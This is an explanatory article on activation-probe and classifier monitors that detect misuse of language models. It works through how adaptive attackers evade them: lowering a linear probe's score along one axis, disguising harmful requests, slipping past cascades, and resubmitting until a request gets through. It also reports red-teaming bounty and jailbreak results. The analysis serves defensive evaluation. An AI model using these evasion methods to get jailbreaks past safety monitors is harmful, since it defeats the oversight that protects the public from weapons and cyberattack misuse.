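The second level matters most to a company that keeps its model's weights private. Users can learn little from refusals about a probe that works inside a cascade. Anthropic's cascade would have refused hardly any of the exchanges that its probe escalated, so users would never see most of those escalations. When they do see a refusal, they can't easily tell whether it came from the monitor or the model itself.

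An attacker may know how a monitor works without being able to query it. A company that publishes its monitor's design has to assume that every attacker knows it. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* therefore proposes a monitor with a secret key, so that knowing the design would not reveal how a particular copy scores a prompt.

Attackers with full access to a model have defeated monitors of this kind. Such access is mainly a concern with open models, whose weights anyone can download. People who run their own copy can also leave the monitor out, so it protects only services whose operators choose to use it.

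### One component out of thousands

A linear probe is vulnerable because its score depends on a single component of the activation. We can split any activation x into a part along the axis w and a remainder r that is perpendicular to it:

x = a(w/‖w‖) + r, where w·r = 0

The score is then

s = w·x + b = a‖w‖ + b

The score does not depend on the remainder, r. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, r can vary in 4,095 independent directions. If a disguised request has a low value of a, the probe will miss it, even if r contains everything the model needs to interpret and answer the request.

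The normal-curve model gives a sense of how much a lower score matters. If attackers reduce their scores by c standard deviations, the detection rate falls from Φ(d′ − z) to Φ(d′ − z − c). At a false-positive rate of 1%, this gives:

| AUROC before the attackers adapt | Detection, no change | Scores lowered by 1 | Scores lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 49% | 15% |

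The operator could respond to a drop of one standard deviation by lowering the threshold by the same amount. This would restore the original detection rate but raise the false-positive rate from 1% to about 9%.

In practice, users of a hosted service can change activations only through the words they write, which affect every layer at once, and the model still has to understand the request well enough to give a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that had worked against their older text classifiers and found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The large difference suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues expect.

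It would be unwise to rely on this disadvantage to attackers for protection. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, successful jailbreaks tended to have lower harmfulness scores than failed ones, even though nobody had adapted them to the monitor.

### Red-teaming Constitutional Classifiers++

In red-teaming, people try to break a system so that its developer can fix it. In their red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if automated graders found it at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. They classed an attack that worked on six or more questions as a high-risk vulnerability.

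Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours making about 198,000 attempts on the cascade that begins with a linear probe. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. The table compares these results with those for the three earlier systems.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found by these testers |
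|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Cascade with a small language model first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The probe-based cascade has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the earlier cascade's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. The results therefore give little reason to think that adding the probe made the cascade more robust. They are better evidence that the probe, which cut the cascade's computation by a factor of eight, didn't make it much weaker.

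There is somewhat stronger evidence that the newer designs as a group improved on the oldest one. Together, the three later systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest system's rate. If the attempts were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favor slightly less than 5% of the time. But the systems also guarded different Claude models, and for the two cascades the researchers changed the testing conditions by raising the top reward, replacing four of the eight questions and giving testers the old questions and grading criteria for practice.

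The bounty program found no universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade in 569,000 attempts. Experts working outside the program did find some, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

These tests all targeted complete systems. An attack on the probe-based cascade also had to overcome Claude's training to refuse and, if the probe escalated the exchange, the second classifier. The result therefore does not measure how well the probe alone would resist attack.

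It does contain some information about the probe, because the classifiers could only stop exchanges that the probe had already flagged. But the probe's threshold was low enough to escalate about one exchange in 18. A probe that refused users by itself would need a much higher threshold, so attackers would not have to lower its score nearly as much to evade it.

### Adapted attacks on the Gemini probes

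The Gemini study measured probes separately. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise harmful requests about cyberattacks, and used an automated grader to check that the answers were still harmful. Otherwise, a rewrite that made a request harmless would have looked like a successful attack. The table shows the share of these attacks and the share of published jailbreaks that each monitor missed.

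| Monitor | Published jailbreaks missed | Adapted attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, moving average | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Rolling attention | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's best design | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The rolling attention probe missed one in 40 published jailbreaks but more than two in five adapted attacks. A monitor's record against published jailbreaks can therefore be a very poor guide to its performance against new ones. The linear probe with a moving average missed the fewest adapted attacks in the table, but it also flagged most harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

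A variant of rolling attention that combined its token scores differently missed only 23.0% of the adapted attacks. It also flagged 12.8% of hard benign prompts about cybersecurity, compared with 6.7% for the version in the table, so part of the improvement may come from flagging more prompts in general.

These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because every monitor was tested on the same 431 prompts rather than on attacks tailored to it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

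### Combining monitors that make different mistakes

Suppose an operator ran both the rolling attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt and stopped any prompt that either one flagged. If their misses were independent, both would miss 42.5% × 20.7%, or about 9%, of the adapted attacks. If the probe also missed every attack that Flash missed, the pair would miss 20.7%, so the benefit depends on how much their misses overlap. The pair would also stop every harmless prompt that either monitor flagged by mistake.

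A cascade doesn't give the full benefit, because the second monitor never sees the attacks that the probe misses.

Cunningham and colleagues' evidence that a probe and a text classifier make fairly independent errors comes from recorded attacks. No one has published a similar comparison for attackers who adapt to both monitors, and such attackers could search specifically for prompts that both miss. The red-teaming results show that a system combining a probe with a classifier can be hard to break, but not how much of the difficulty comes from combining them.

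### Reading many layers and tracking changes across them

A probe that reads every layer still adds the layers' scores into one number. If three layers contribute scores of 5, 3 and 2, the total is 10. An attack that leaves the first score at 5 but changes the others to −1 and −2 lowers the total to 2. Reading more layers therefore adds protection only to the extent that it is hard to find a single prompt that changes several layers' scores in the way the attacker wants.

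In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues tested probes against simulated attackers who knew the monitor's layers, weights and threshold. The probes are small neural networks that read the last token in open models. The attack defeated a single-layer probe in every case, but defeated a monitor that combined several layers in at most 58% of cases. Changes that lowered the harmfulness score in early layers often raised it in deeper ones.

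This is good evidence that reading several layers makes a monitor harder to defeat but does not make it secure. The 58% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which gives a detection accuracy above 94% under adaptive attack.

Liu and colleagues then tested a stricter version, in which the attack also had to keep the activations close to those of a refused request at every monitored layer. The attack consistently failed, and they conclude that their monitor makes such attacks practically infeasible. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because a different method of attack might succeed. The extra condition was also part of the attack's objective, so the test shows that the condition is hard to satisfy, but not that a working monitor can enforce it without flagging many harmless prompts.

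Results can differ greatly between models. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes that read activations as the model begins to reply. A probe on Llama caught 65% of the attacks designed with knowledge of the probe, while the corresponding probe on Mistral caught no adapted attacks of any kind. In one test the Llama probe appeared to stop every attack, but it also stopped every harmless prompt written in the same style. Any claim that a probe is robust therefore needs a false-positive rate measured on harmless prompts that resemble the adapted attacks.

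### Limiting what users learn from refusals

An operator can try to make adaptation harder by giving users less information, for example by not saying which monitor caused a refusal. The only direct evidence here is from an automated attacker. In early experiments, Kramár and colleagues gave it ten turns and told it after each one whether it had got past the monitor and whether Gemini's answer was harmful. They compared its success with what ten independent first attempts would achieve. If M of N first attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success in T independent attempts is

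1 − (1 − M/N)ᵀ

The attacker did worse with feedback, on average over 100 requests, than this formula predicts for independent attempts. Sharing successes and failures between parallel runs gave it a negligible advantage over repetition.

Hiding the monitor's decisions would have done little to stop that attacker, which made poor use of them. A skilled person or a newer model could probably learn more from them. Vague refusals also leave harmless users unable to tell what to change.

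The comparison does show how effective simple repetition can be. Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds because randomness in the monitor's decisions would help attackers who resubmit a request until it gets through.

### Reviewing accounts instead of single prompts

Repeated attempts also give the operator more evidence. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding without an alarm, a 60% chance of setting off an alarm and a 20% chance of failing without one. An attacker who faces no consequences has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If the operator closes the account at the first alarm, the chance of succeeding before then is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. If the operator waits for the third alarm, the chance rises to 58%.

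With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, about 8% of harmless users who send 100 prompts would set off at least three alarms, so it makes more sense to review an account after repeated alarms than to close it automatically. Counting alarms per account also assumes that an attacker can't easily open another one.

Anthropic's report on the safeguards for its most capable models in 2025 lists access controls, later review of conversations and threat intelligence alongside real-time classifiers. Anthropic's *Security* page describes a September 2026 report on malicious operations that staff identified and disrupted over eight months. These disruptions are evidence that such review catches some misuse, but no one has published an estimate of the share it misses.

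*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that asks Claude, after each of its replies, whether the conversation may be harmful and how urgently a person should look at it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of those with high priority. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, which may itself have missed attacks.

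Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This is direct evidence that using monitors with different errors helps on real traffic. Attackers who adapt could still be a problem, because a conversation that gets the model to help might also lead it to classify the request as harmless.

### Retraining on new attacks

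An operator that finds an attack can add examples of it to the training data and refit the axis, which takes little computation. Government testers in the United States and Britain evaluated several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how their findings helped strengthen the safeguards.

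Retraining can fix one weakness and create another, as happened when Tehabsim and colleagues changed a detector's reference prompts. An operator should therefore test a retrained monitor on older attack families, on benign traffic and on attacks discovered only after the retraining. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit a monitor to a limited set of cases.

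### Why no finite exercise proves robustness

Suppose one attempt in 500,000 would reveal a universal jailbreak. The chance that 198,000 independent attempts find nothing is (1 − 1/500,000)^198,000, or about 67%. If the public then makes another million attempts of the same kind, the chance that someone finds one is about 86%. With no successes in n attempts, the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, which is one in 66,000 for this program.

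Even that limit applies only to attempts like those in the test. Attackers choose their attempts instead of drawing them at random, and they can use tools the testers lacked. They also need to succeed only once, since they can reuse or share a method that works.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype of the first Constitutional Classifiers withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers in a later bounty program found a universal jailbreak for a later version. The prototype may have been harder to break because it refused many harmless requests.

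Automated attacks can find jailbreaks that human testers miss. In one bounty program for a biosecurity classifier, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions, plus weaker ones for three others. Anthropic has since built Anvil, an automated red-teaming system based on Claude. It found more severe jailbreaks than human testers had in 23 of 24 biosecurity test settings and matched them in the other, according to a Chinese press report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). This took less than 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*. These results are for safeguards in general, not a linear probe, but they show that when human testers find few jailbreaks, the reason can be the testers' own limits.

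A red-team exercise can prove that a weakness exists and estimate how much work a certain kind of attacker needs to find one. To keep that estimate current, the operator has to repeat the exercise with the best available tools and whenever the system changes, including changes to ordinary software. During their own development and testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could create effective jailbreaks that no improvement to the axis would have prevented.
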